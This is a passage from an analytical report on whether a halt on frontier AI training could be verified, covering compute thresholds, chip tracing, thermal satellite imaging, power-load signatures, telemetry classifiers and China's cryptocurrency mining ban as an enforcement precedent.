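| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 4 years |
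| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 145 days |

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be very strict, since the largest runs of 2024 were many times that size. Remote observation can't enforce it. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass the limit in about three days, and even the container with 100 could do so in under ten months. For a state that already had the larger site, the breakout time, from the decision to cheat to the end of a forbidden run, would be a few days.

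A limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 500 times looser than one of 10²⁴ FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need four years to reach it, which gives the other side many more chances to notice a delivery, a leak or an unusual electricity bill. A site ten times as large would still need less than five months. So under a loose limit the search can concentrate on large sites, where satellites are most useful, but each side can legally train far more capable models than under a strict one.

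Published proposals for a ceiling on training runs fall on both sides of this divide. Koopmanschap and Barten list four: Scher and colleagues propose 10²⁴ FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10²⁵, and Aguirre proposes 10²⁷, as do Miotti and colleagues. The 10 MW site would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷.

Miotti and colleagues would also ban any cluster faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s. A cluster of that size is about the smallest that Clymer's classifier has been shown to find. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of clusters with as few as 16 H100s. Satellites won't find clusters that small, so their plan has to depend mainly on tracking the chips.

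In *Is a pause enforceable?*, a short summary of their paper, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This threshold doesn't account for time, since a cheater with only 10,000 H100s could still finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 289 days. Under a halt, the cheater may not mind the delay, because the honest side isn't supposed to be training anything larger in the meantime. The 10,000 figure is therefore reassuring only if the run would take longer than the cheater could keep the site secret.

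The figure will also go out of date, because cooling equipment shows how much heat a site produces, not how much computation it does. If performance per watt keeps improving by a factor of about 1.6 a year, chips two years newer than the H100 would deliver 10,000 H100-equivalents from about 4 MW. That is well below 10 MW and not far above the largest site the classifier missed. Koopmanschap and Barten add that better algorithms will reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit. Satellites could help enforce the limit at the start of a halt, but within some years the limit might have to be too low for them to help.

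Splitting the work among several sites makes it harder to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points to the growing success of decentralised training, in which many smaller clusters work on one model. Ten sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each could do roughly the work of one 10 MW site, minus what they lose to slower connections, and each would have the kind of cooling equipment found on a hotel.

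### Sites that someone is hiding

So far the search has been for data centers that nobody disguised, and Clymer's test presumably was too. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. They rate none of the three kinds of remote observation as fully effective, at any size of site, against an owner who is trying to hide it. They describe this part of their analysis as under-investigated, and how well intelligence agencies would do by combining all their methods can't be determined from public research.

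As the table above shows, a hidden site at the bottom of that range could exceed only the stricter limits, while one at the top could exceed any limit up to 10²⁷ FLOP in less than ten months.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that intelligence agencies already have ways to detect underground construction and could use them to find underground data centers. But according to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sensors have to be near the suspected site, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

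A declared data center could also conceal an undeclared one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the design of nuclear facilities. Similar checks could confirm that a data center had no hidden rooms for extra chips, which satellite images would not reveal.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

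Another approach is to start with the number of chips that factories have delivered and trace where they went. Epoch AI has the best public map of large AI data centers. In November 2025, the sites on it held an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Koopmanschap and Barten were still using that figure in 2026. This means that nobody outside government has published a location for most of the world's AI chips, though those chips aren't necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI began with the largest and most visible sites.

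Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace most of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

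This offers very little reassurance. A million H100s in one place would reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. A single owner is unlikely to have all the missing chips, but a state would need only 1% of them for the 10 MW site.

Smuggling gives some idea of how inaccurate sales records can be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and Epoch AI infers the rest. The smuggled chips may well be in commercial data centers doing ordinary work. But if the US government relied on sales records to check China's declarations, it could miss a very large number of chips.

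The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is more optimistic. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China locate nearly all their chips and move them to data centers that the other side can audit. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the project expects to find 98.5% of existing chips. The giant sites are hard to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the smaller ones.

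The project itself estimates with 80% confidence that if China began a competent effort a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The 1.5% that Alexander leaves untraced is near the pessimistic end of that range. A reader quotes the project's estimate in the discussion below *Additional research for Plan A*, the project's post on open questions.

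A small percentage can still be a lot of chips. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents of hidden chips, without adjusting for the chance that the United States later finds them. That would be less than 1.4% of the world total only if the total exceeded 100 million H100-equivalents, so the scenario assumes much more building. At 40% of peak speed, the hidden chips would pass 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days.

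Yet Alexander reports that, by the project's calculations, a secret effort of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This estimate is of how soon a cheater could overtake everyone else, while the earlier one is of how soon it could break a FLOP limit. Plan A lets open, monitored AI projects keep growing, mostly by adding computing power, which the secret effort can't copy as it can an algorithm. Under a plain training halt, the honest side would stop advancing, so the same hidden chips would probably be dangerous much sooner. The project also admits to "substantial uncertainty" about covert efforts and says that members of its team had different intuitions.

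People may be the best remaining source of evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes anonymous channels for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and those close to them, and financial intelligence to spot chip rentals or hiring. It also suggests sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a secret project. A witness could say what the chips were computing, which a satellite image can't show. A large secret site would need many people to build and run it, and any of them might talk. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need far fewer, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect this kind of evidence, too, to become scarcer as sites shrink.

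## Electricity load: can it tell training from inference?

A rival that has found a data center but has no source inside it still has to work out what the chips are doing. The best remaining evidence is the electricity going in and the heat coming out. The estimates for Ajman and Colossus covered only capacity, whereas the actual load can help show whether a site is running, how hard it is running, and whether its chips are training a model or doing inference. The evidence is weakest on the last question, which is the one that matters for a training halt.

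### Heat seen from orbit

A working data center has to get rid of heat, so its chillers and transformers are warmer than an idle one's. SatVu, a British company, photographs this heat from orbit in infrared at 3.5 metres per pixel, seven times coarser than the images Krawec needs to identify equipment. An analyst would probably find the chillers in a sharper photograph and use the thermal image to check whether they are on.

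SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, worked only from June to December 2023, according to the European Space Agency. SatVu (2026) announced the launch of HotSat-2 on 30 March 2026, and SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported the start of commercial service in June. HotSat-2's first pictures, in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), show energy sites in Cuba, India and Australia, but no data center.

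SatVu's main example of a data center is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company didn't name the mine, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms owns a mine in Rockdale that uses about 700 MW. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports SatVu's claim that heat from the chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the campus were running and which were dormant.

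SatVu (2025) released this image in December 2025 and described the activity in it as "near-real-time". But Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* says the image came from HotSat-1, so it was about two years old. It may still accurately record one day in 2023, but it can't show how quickly SatVu could warn a customer that a site had started up.

SatVu's sales article for investors, *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), goes further. It claims that thermal images often show, days or weeks before any public announcement, that a new data center has started operating, and can show which substations are under load. The article gives no error rate and doesn't compare any of its images with meter readings. It also promises monitoring "regardless of weather", although thick cloud blocks thermal infrared.

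The Cuban image is closer to a test. HotSat-2 photographed the Hermanos Díaz refinery on 25 April 2026, two days before the Cuban government announced the first refined products from domestic crude. But SatVu published the picture on 7 May, when it was already public that the refinery was running. A proper test would give analysts dated thermal images of several data centers and ask them which buildings were running and how hard, before showing them the utility's figures.

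The basic claim is still plausible. At Southaven, thermal footage from a drone showed which turbines were working and which were idle, though a drone flies much closer than a satellite. SatVu's chief executive told The National (*Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings*, 2026) that the company's cameras can pick out a vehicle, while older public satellites can pick out only a building. SatVu plans a fleet of eight satellites and hopes eventually to offer 20 passes a day. A forbidden run lasting weeks would then appear in many images, if the weather was clear.

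But those images would show only heat. The computers in Rockdale were mining bitcoin, and an AI data center with the same load and cooling equipment would look much the same.

### From heat to megawatts

Estimating how much power a site is using is harder, because a thermal image records surface temperature rather than the amount of heat given off. A chiller running its fans at full speed may be no hotter than one running them at half speed, and wind and air temperature affect both. An analyst could probably tell a busy hall from an idle one, but would need reference measurements from similar equipment to tell whether it was drawing 60 MW or 90 MW.

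A meter on the grid connection measures a site's load directly. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that utilities usually compare planned and actual use at intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. A government can demand such records at home, as China did when it banned cryptocurrency mining, but it would normally need a rival to hand over its own. The meter also misses any electricity that the site generates itself, as Colossus did with its gas turbines.

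A reliable load figure would give a more accurate limit on how much training a site could do in a given time. At its full 100 MW, the Ajman site could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks. If the meter never showed more than 30 MW, no more than about 25,000 H100s could be working at once, and the same run would take nearly four months. A low reading could therefore reassure a rival about a half-empty site. A high reading would prove much less, since an owner who obeys the halt also wants to keep expensive chips busy.

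Sudden changes in load are also hard to interpret. A drop of several hundred megawatts might mean that the owner has stopped a large training run, or that data centers have disconnected themselves because the grid voltage fluctuated. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* reports that about 1.5 gigawatts of data centers in Northern Virginia went offline for the second reason one July, and another 1.8 gigawatts the following February.

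### Why a training run makes power swing

Large training runs have a distinctive electrical signature, but it lasts only seconds. Training proceeds in short rounds. In each round, every chip uses its own share of the examples to calculate how the weights should change. The chips then exchange results so that every copy of the model receives the same update, and none can start the next round until the exchange finishes.

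Choukse and colleagues measured the power draw of a large training job on H100 chips. A chip draws close to its rated maximum while calculating, and its draw can fall almost to its idle level while it exchanges data with other chips. Depending on the job, the cycle may repeat once a second or faster, or only once every tens of seconds. Most of the variation they recorded was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. Since a single job can occupy more than 100,000 chips, they put the swings at tens or hundreds of megawatts.

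The size of the swing comes from the chips moving together. If N chips each vary by s watts around their average, then the variation in the total is roughly

N × s, if they rise and fall in step

√N × s, if each varies independently

With 100,000 chips and a variation of 200 watts each, the first formula gives 20 MW and the second gives 0.06 MW. Chips that answer users' queries are much closer to the second case, because the queries arrive at different times and take different amounts of work. The chips aren't fully independent, since several often share one copy of the model. But even if the power use of the chips in every group of eight varied together, the total would vary by only about 0.18 MW.

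Inference probably uses more electricity in the afternoon than at night, because users send more queries then. This daily pattern is a weak clue, since a service may have customers on several continents who are awake at different times, and an operator can fill quiet hours with work that isn't urgent. Slides from the CIGRE US National Committee (2025), part of an association of power engineers, describe the load of cloud and traditional data centers as typically constant and that of AI training centers as highly variable. A load with no daily rhythm could therefore come from a training run or an ordinary cloud business.

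The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability in the United States and Canada, describes fast power swings of hundreds of megawatts during training as a "high likelihood, high impact" risk, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*. NERC's guideline for grid companies, *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), lists oscillations from large loads among the dangers already "clearly demonstrated and observed". NERC's definition of a large load also covers cryptocurrency mines, hydrogen plants and the arc furnaces that melt steel, so an observer couldn't assume that every oscillation came from AI.

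Ordinary electricity records would not show the power swings that training causes. If the power rises and falls once a second, a 15-minute average blends 900 cycles into one number. To follow a swing of three cycles a second, an instrument has to take more than six readings a second and be on the right part of the grid. Satellite images would not show the swings either, because each one captures a single moment and the cooling system responds too slowly to heat up and cool down with every round of training.

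### Why operators flatten the load

Operators have good reasons to get rid of these swings, whether or not a halt is in force. Power stations can't follow them, because generators need between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, according to NVIDIA. The swings can also cause resonance. Long transmission lines and the shafts of large turbines have natural frequencies, and a load that pulses at one of those frequencies can set off vibrations that grow until they damage equipment.

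In January 2019 a faulty power plant in Florida set off an oscillation in the grid that continued until its operators took the unit out of service. Choukse and colleagues put the disturbance behind it at about 200 MW and warn that the synchronised part of a large training load could be much greater. Some utilities therefore limit how fast a data center may change its load and how much it may vary at the dangerous frequencies. The paper describes three ways to comply:

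- Software can give the chips extra work during the exchanges. The Microsoft team built a program called Firefly that fills the gaps with matrix multiplications whose results nobody needs. It could hold a chip at up to 100% of its rated power, and it slowed the real work by less than 5%.
- The chip can enforce a minimum power draw. Nvidia's GB200 has settings for this minimum, for how fast power may rise or fall, and for how long the chip keeps drawing power after its work stops. In a simulation with the minimum at 90% of rated power, the job used 10.5% more energy.
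- Batteries or other storage in the racks can charge during the exchanges and discharge during the calculations. This wastes little energy but requires more equipment.

The GB200's settings still let power draw vary by at least 20% of rated power, so they couldn't by themselves keep a 100 MW job within a 10 MW band. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining the chip settings with energy storage. *Power stabilization for AI training datacenters* (BrijeshW, 2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, lists stabilising the load on the utility among the problems the company had to solve to run its largest machines.

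Fast measurements can therefore give good evidence that a site is training a large model, but little evidence that it isn't. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer starts with a 10% suspicion that a site is training one. Because most operators smooth the load, only 20% of training sites show a visible swing, while 1% of other sites do. Seeing a swing would raise the suspicion to 69%, but seeing none would lower it only to about 8%. This asymmetry will grow as more operators install smoothing equipment. Smoothing also weakens MIRI's proposal to monitor power from outside after an initial visit, since a smoothed training run may look much like innocent use.

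A swing wouldn't prove a breach either, because the training run behind it might be small enough to be legal.

### Reading the chips themselves

Measurements from inside the building are much more informative. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Robi Rahman of MIRI and Sabiha Tajdari of the University of Virginia tried to recognise training from readings that Nvidia chips already produce about themselves. They recorded nine quantities once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and the traffic between the chip and the rest of the computer. A company could share these readings without revealing its model's weights or data.

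They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop model to the B200, one of Nvidia's large data-center chips:

| Kind of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 867 | Language and image models, including 421 runs that the researchers disguised as something else |
| Inference | 352 | Chatbots, image generation, speech recognition |
| Other | 185 | Scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video processing, idle chips |

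They then used part of the data to build a random forest, a program that takes a vote among several hundred decision trees, and tested it on other runs. Given 30 seconds of readings, it correctly labelled a chip as training or not training 98.2% of the time. It was also at least 99.4% accurate on types of Nvidia chip that were missing from the data used to build it.

The result is more encouraging than the UN Scientific Advisory Board's conclusion that energy meters on individual chips couldn't verify what the chips were computing. The two are compatible because the classifier uses eight readings besides power. But the classifier is still far from being able to verify a halt.

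False alarms would be a problem at scale. The classifier wrongly labelled 3.06% of the non-training samples as training. In a data center with 100,000 chips running only inference, it would flag about 3,000 of them in any half-minute. Nearly two-thirds of the test runs were training, which also makes the results look better than they would where training is rare. If only 1% of the observed work were training, about three in four alarms would be false. An inspector could ignore brief alarms and look for thousands of chips that stay flagged for days. That would remove random errors, but not errors caused by a legitimate service that resembles training.

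Rahman and Tajdari's tests were also small, with at most eight chips in one machine, while a forbidden run might use tens of thousands. They tested no chips from other manufacturers. Training across several chips was easier to recognise than training on one, because communication between chips leaves additional traces. This may well hold for larger systems, but tests on eight chips can't establish that. The classifier was less reliable against new disguises, and in the hardest case it caught only 43% of samples.

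Above all, the method needs the cooperation of the data center's operator. A customer who rents chips usually can't alter the readings, so a cloud company could use the classifier on its own tenants. But the owner of the hardware controls the software that reports the readings and could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari say that an outside regulator would need readings that the owner can't tamper with, a signed channel to carry them, and proof that the monitoring program is the agreed one. The classifier therefore can't be used on a site seen only by satellite, and a state would have to let its rival help choose and check the monitoring equipment before the 98.2% result applied.

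Rahman and Tajdari identify one difference that no software can remove. Training takes about three times as much computation as inference to process the same amount of text, because it adds a pass that works out adjustments to the model, and this pass takes twice as much computation as the one that produces the output. They argue that this makes energy an especially robust sign, but it is one only if the observer knows how much text the chips processed. From outside, a site training on a certain amount of text could look exactly like one doing inference on three times as much.

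### Reinforcement learning looks mostly like inference

The classifier's categories cover all 867 training runs, and none is named reinforcement learning. This gap is important because inference, when the model produces its attempts at each task, can use most of the electricity in reinforcement learning.

The clearest figures come from Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds up the energy used in each stage of its development. During reinforcement learning, one group of H100 GPUs generated attempts at tasks while another updated the model's weights. The paper describes the first group's work as "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment".

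The table gives the figures for the final training of the largest reasoning model, which has 32 billion weights. The base model's average power is calculated from the paper's totals for energy and chip-hours, after removing server and cooling overhead.

| Stage | Energy used by the data center | Average power per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | 1,515 MWh | about 650 watts |
| Reinforcement learning: generating attempts | about 86 MWh | about 600 watts |
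| Reinforcement learning: updating the weights | less than 13 MWh | 130 to 220 watts |

The chips that generated attempts drew nearly as much power as the chips that trained the base model. The chips that changed the weights drew far less, because they spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for new attempts. An inspector who expected training to use the most power would have suspected the wrong chips. Rahman and Tajdari cite a study of Microsoft's cloud in which training used more power than inference, so which uses more evidently depends on the kind of training and how the operator organises it.

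By these figures, Olmo 3's base model took over 90% of the energy for the model's final training, and generating attempts took only about 5%. A state training a new model from nothing would therefore still have to do a great deal of ordinary synchronised training. But if it already had a strong base model when the halt began, it could skip that stage and improve the model through reinforcement learning alone. A very large share of the energy would then go to inference-like work. Morrison and colleagues attribute 87% of the energy for Olmo 3's training after the base model to generating attempts.

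Other measurements suggest a more even split. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) timed 60 training steps on another model with 32 billion weights. Generating attempts took 49% of the time with ordinary tasks and 58% with tasks that needed longer reasoning. These are shares of time rather than energy, and they come from what the paper calls a small-scale illustration. Even so, the chips would have spent about half of each step on the same kind of work as a chatbot service.

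The electrical pattern also depends on how the operator divides the work. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) reports measurements by Nvidia researchers of three arrangements on H100 and GB200 chips. In the simplest, the same chips alternate between generating attempts and updating the weights, so the power draw changes as they switch. In another, separate groups of chips do the two jobs but wait for each other. In the third, both groups work at the same time, and the updates use attempts finished earlier. A site using the third arrangement would probably have the steadiest total load, since neither job has to stop for the other.

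Sharma and colleagues wanted to save energy, not identify training. They lowered the chips' clock speeds during work that gains little from running faster. In the best case, this cut the chips' energy use by 28% for the same amount of training and slowed the training by less than 1%. Their largest tests used only 80 chips, but operators of larger sites have the same incentive to save electricity. So a power profile that inspectors recorded one year might not match the next year's training, even if the operator had nothing to hide.

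Reinforcement learning still differs from a chatbot service in that the chips generating attempts must receive new weights as training proceeds, while a chatbot's weights stay the same from one query to the next. Sharma and colleagues treat this transfer as a short, separate phase with its own power demand. An inspector would be more likely to detect the transfer in the data center's internal network traffic than in its electricity use.

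## China's ban on cryptocurrency mining: electricity records as evidence

China outlawed cryptocurrency mining in 2021 and has enforced the ban partly by using electricity records. Mining fills buildings with specialised computers, uses a lot of power and can move when its owners want to hide it. The government could read its own country's meters, so the result gives a rough idea of how much electricity records can help enforce a ban under good conditions.

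### How mining works

Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, records payments in a chain of blocks, and miners compete to add the next one. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) describes the contest. A miner takes a batch of new payments, adds a number, and runs the result through a fixed formula whose output looks random. If the output starts with enough zeros, the miner wins a prize, which since April 2024 has been 3.125 bitcoin plus fees. Otherwise the miner tries another number. The network adjusts the difficulty so that somebody wins about every ten minutes.

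The number of guesses per second is called the hash rate. Large hash rates are measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), where 1 EH/s is 10¹⁸ guesses per second. Nearly all bitcoin miners now use chips that are built only for this task and are useless for training AI.

A mining machine earns money only while it is guessing, and electricity is its main running cost. Owners therefore tend to run their machines at full power day and night, although some in Texas switch off when power becomes expensive. Because the machines never wait for each other's results, a mine also lacks the rapid power swings of a large training run, and its meter shows a big, steady load.

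### The measures of 2021

Inner Mongolia, a northern region with cheap coal power, was among the first to act. In May 2021 its planning agency proposed measures against mining and gave the public seven days to comment instead of the usual month, according to FinanceFeeds' *China adds crypto mining to “phased-out” industries*. The region also opened a hotline for reporting suspected mines. Directives from the State Council, China's cabinet, set off a national crackdown. In June, Sichuan, a province with plentiful hydropower, told its power companies to look for mines among their customers and cut off any they found. China Banking News reports that mines in Xinjiang also closed that year.

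On 24 September the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, issued a notice with the central bank and nine other authorities that prohibited new mining projects and set out how to deal with existing ones. According to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), the central government would take the ban on new projects into account when assessing how well local governments saved energy. This gave local officials a reason to act on their meter readings, even if a mine was a good customer of the local power plant.

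In the notice, the Chinese government also told officials to watch for abnormal electricity use and banned mining under the name of a data center. It evidently expected miners to pass off their work as another kind of computing.

In November the planning agency turned to industrial-scale mines and to state-owned organisations that were mining, according to CGTN's *China to further rectify virtual currency mining activities* (2021). Organisations caught mining could face punitive electricity charges, Forkast reports. Global Times' *China's top economic planner further regulates virtual currency mining* (2021) predicted that the campaign would also reach family workshops. In January 2022 the agency announced it had added mining to its list of obsolete industries.

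An inspector who follows up a suspicious meter reading can tell whether a site is mining bitcoin by looking inside, because bitcoin machines do nothing else. Under a training halt, finding AI chips would not prove a violation, because the chips have uses other than training.

### The fall to zero and the return

China had about half of the world's bitcoin mining before the ban, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*. The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021) had reported that this share was already shrinking, so the ban can't explain all of the decline that followed.

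The best-known series, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), shows China's reported hash rate dropping to practically zero in July and August 2021, then jumping to more than a fifth of the world total in September. The world totals and the last column in the table are calculated from the published shares.

| Month | World total | China, as reported | China's share | All other countries |
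|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 121 EH/s | about 0 | about 0% | 121 EH/s |
| September 2021 | 137 EH/s | 30.5 EH/s | 22.3% | 106 EH/s |
| January 2022 | 188 EH/s | 39.6 EH/s | 21.1% | 148 EH/s |

The world total and the national shares come from different kinds of evidence. Anyone can estimate the total from the public chain of blocks:

world hash rate = average number of guesses needed per block ÷ average time between blocks

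This total fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021. By 21 December it had recovered to 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban. The fall of roughly 70% is more than China's entire share, so the lowest day probably exaggerates the drop, since daily figures depend partly on miners' luck. Even so, a drop that large means a great many machines stopped.

The blockchain doesn't record where the machines are, so Cambridge relied on data from four mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their guesses and share the rewards. A pool can see each miner's internet address, which usually indicates a country. But if a miner connects through a virtual private network or another proxy, the pool sees the proxy's location instead. The same data put 3.06% of world mining in Germany and 1.97% in Ireland, where Cambridge knows of no significant mines.

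Cambridge thinks many Chinese miners probably kept working through the summer behind foreign proxies, then switched to Chinese ones as they grew more confident. Miners earn more through a nearby proxy, since a delay can cost them the reward. Cambridge doubts that the industry vanished and came back, because nobody could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month.

The table supports this explanation. From August to September the world total rose by 16 EH/s while China's reported figure rose by 30.5, so mining in all other countries combined would have had to shrink by about 14.5 EH/s. That is unlikely, because miners were moving abroad at the time. If mining elsewhere didn't shrink, at least 14.5 EH/s of the "foreign" mining in August was in China. China would then have had at least 12% of the world total in a month when its reported share was zero.

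The ban had a large effect, but the reported figure of zero mostly reflected where miners wanted to appear to be. A rival that accepted that figure would have declared the ban a complete success.

### Mining in China five years later

Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, puts China at 12.2% of world mining in mid-2026, or about 115 EH/s, behind only the United States and Russia. The figure comes from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by Luxor, which sells equipment and services to miners. According to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), the service combines pool data with information on machine sales and on the software that runs the machines. It therefore depends less on internet addresses than the Cambridge series does, but Philpot gives no margin of error.

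If the estimate is about right, China now has a higher hash rate than before the ban, when its half of the world total was about 75 EH/s. Newer machines need less electricity per guess, so mining there may still use less electricity than it did then. The Congressional Research Service lists two recent models that use 21 and 26 joules per trillion guesses. At those rates, 115 EH/s would draw between 2.4 and 3 gigawatts before cooling, which is at least 24 times Ajman's planned capacity and enough to run two million H100s.

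China's power companies probably haven't overlooked all of this mining. Some mines may survive because local officials tolerate them, and others because they have their own power supply or are too small to notice. The hash rate doesn't show which of these reasons apply.

Enforcement has continued. Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) mentions rumours of police raids in October 2025, when China's estimated hash rate was 145 EH/s. By mid-2026 it had fallen by 21%, and the world total by only about 9%, which fits Philpot's view that enforcement in Xinjiang was reducing hidden capacity. But between March and June 2026 China's hash rate fell by 4% and the United States' by 8%, so the low bitcoin price is probably enough to explain that part of the decline.

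By contrast, a survey of miners in 2024 did not place China among the top five countries by reported power use, according to the Congressional Research Service. Kazakhstan was fifth, with 2.6%. The survey covered about 48% of the world's hash rate. It may understate China's share, because it assigned miners to countries by their headquarters and because miners who are breaking the law have little reason to respond.

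### The American attempt to count mines

Mining is legal in most of the United States, yet the federal government has had trouble working out how much electricity mining uses. The U.S. Energy Information Administration, the Department of Energy's statistics agency, tried two methods in *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024).

The top-down method started with Cambridge's estimate that bitcoin mining worldwide used between 67 and 240 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023. The agency multiplied this by the American share of mining, about 38%, and got between 25 and 91 TWh, or 0.6% to 2.3% of US electricity use. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly which machines miners own. The low figure is based on efficient machines, and the high figure on the least efficient machines that could still make a profit. The 38% share was also two years old, because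 Cambridge had published nothing newer.

For the bottom-up method, the agency searched trade publications, company accounts, news articles and miners' replies to members of Congress, and identified 137 mines. It found the maximum power use of 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 MW. If those mines ran at 80% of that on average, they would use about 70 TWh a year.

The top of the top-down range is more than three times the bottom, so almost any plausible estimate would fall within it, as the bottom-up figure does. The bottom-up figure also leaves out 36 known sites and all the unknown ones. The agency explains that mines vary widely in size, are hard to identify among millions of electricity customers, and tend to move to where power is cheaper.

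Electricity records did help in a few places. Output at five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania rose sharply from 2021, and a growing share of it was used on site. An investigator would hope to find this pattern, but the agency relied on press articles and company reports to connect the plants with mining. The records confirmed a lead from another source, much as satellite images did in the search for data centers.

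To get better figures, the agency planned a mandatory monthly survey from February to July 2024. Several mining companies sued instead of answering, according to Earthjustice's *Cryptocurrency Miners Need to Report their Energy Use*. The agency withdrew the survey on 1 March 2024 as part of negotiations with them. According to the Congressional Research Service, it had not tried again to survey the mining industry by April 2026. In March 2026, however, it had announced three voluntary pilot studies of energy use in data centers and said it planned a mandatory survey later.

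Even in its own country, a government therefore needs the legal power to collect electricity records. If a training halt required the US government to declare the electricity use of every American data center, its first declaration might well be incomplete, and a rival could easily mistake the gaps for concealment.

### From mines to training runs

China was looking for private miners who were disobeying the state. In a training halt between rivals, the state is the suspect, and it also controls the electricity meters. It could refuse to share its records, alter them, or leave out one site. It could also power that site from its own generators, as some Chinese miners did to avoid the government. Inspections, hotlines and punitive prices also depend on domestic authority. The mining ban is a much better guide to how China might enforce a halt on Chinese companies than to how the United States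 could check that China was keeping one.

In another respect the mining ban was harder to enforce than a training halt would be. Each guess in mining is independent of the others, so a thousand machines in a thousand sheds can mine about as well as a thousand machines in one hall. Cambridge names using small, scattered sites as one of the main ways Chinese miners hid. Miners could keep each site far below the size at which a data center can be spotted by satellite, and lose very little output. A developer who scattered a training run this way would train more slowly, because the connections between sites are slower. The share of mining that escaped the ban is therefore probably higher than the share of training that would escape a similar effort. Reinforcement learning may be closer to mining, because the chips that generate attempts can work separately for much of the time.

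A training halt would also have to meet a higher standard than the mining ban, because one hidden cluster could make it fail. China wanted to save energy and cut emissions, so closing half the mines would achieve about half of the ban's purpose.

The world's total mining power, or hash rate, is also public. If Chinese officials close mines that supply 10 exahashes per second (EH/s) and the world total soon recovers, they know that the same machines, or others like them, are running somewhere. They can estimate how much mining they have missed even when they can't find it. AI training has no such public total, and the nearest equivalent is the number of chips sold, which doesn't show how their owners use them.

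Finally, a mine can become an AI data center. The mining chips are useless for AI, but the land and grid connection are valuable. Philpot reports that listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing. In Bitcoin We Trust's *Bitcoin Miners Built an Empire. AI Wants the Power* (2026) reports that one of these companies, HIVE, intends to stop mining at its Swedish sites and is considering them for AI. If the new chips drew as much power as the old ones, the monthly electricity records might show little more than a gap while workers replaced the machines.

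## The Ulanqab campus: capacity that could be held for later training

Some of China's new data centers have finished halls and power lines but few working AI chips. If such data centers were built during a training halt, a rival would have to judge how their owners might later use them.

Inner Mongolia, one of the first regions to act against cryptocurrency miners in 2021, now has dozens of data centers under construction, more than any other part of China, according to CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom*. One of the largest is the Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, a city about 350 kilometres northwest of Beijing. Its developer, Envision, is a Chinese green-technology company that makes wind turbines.

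### From farmland to a first phase

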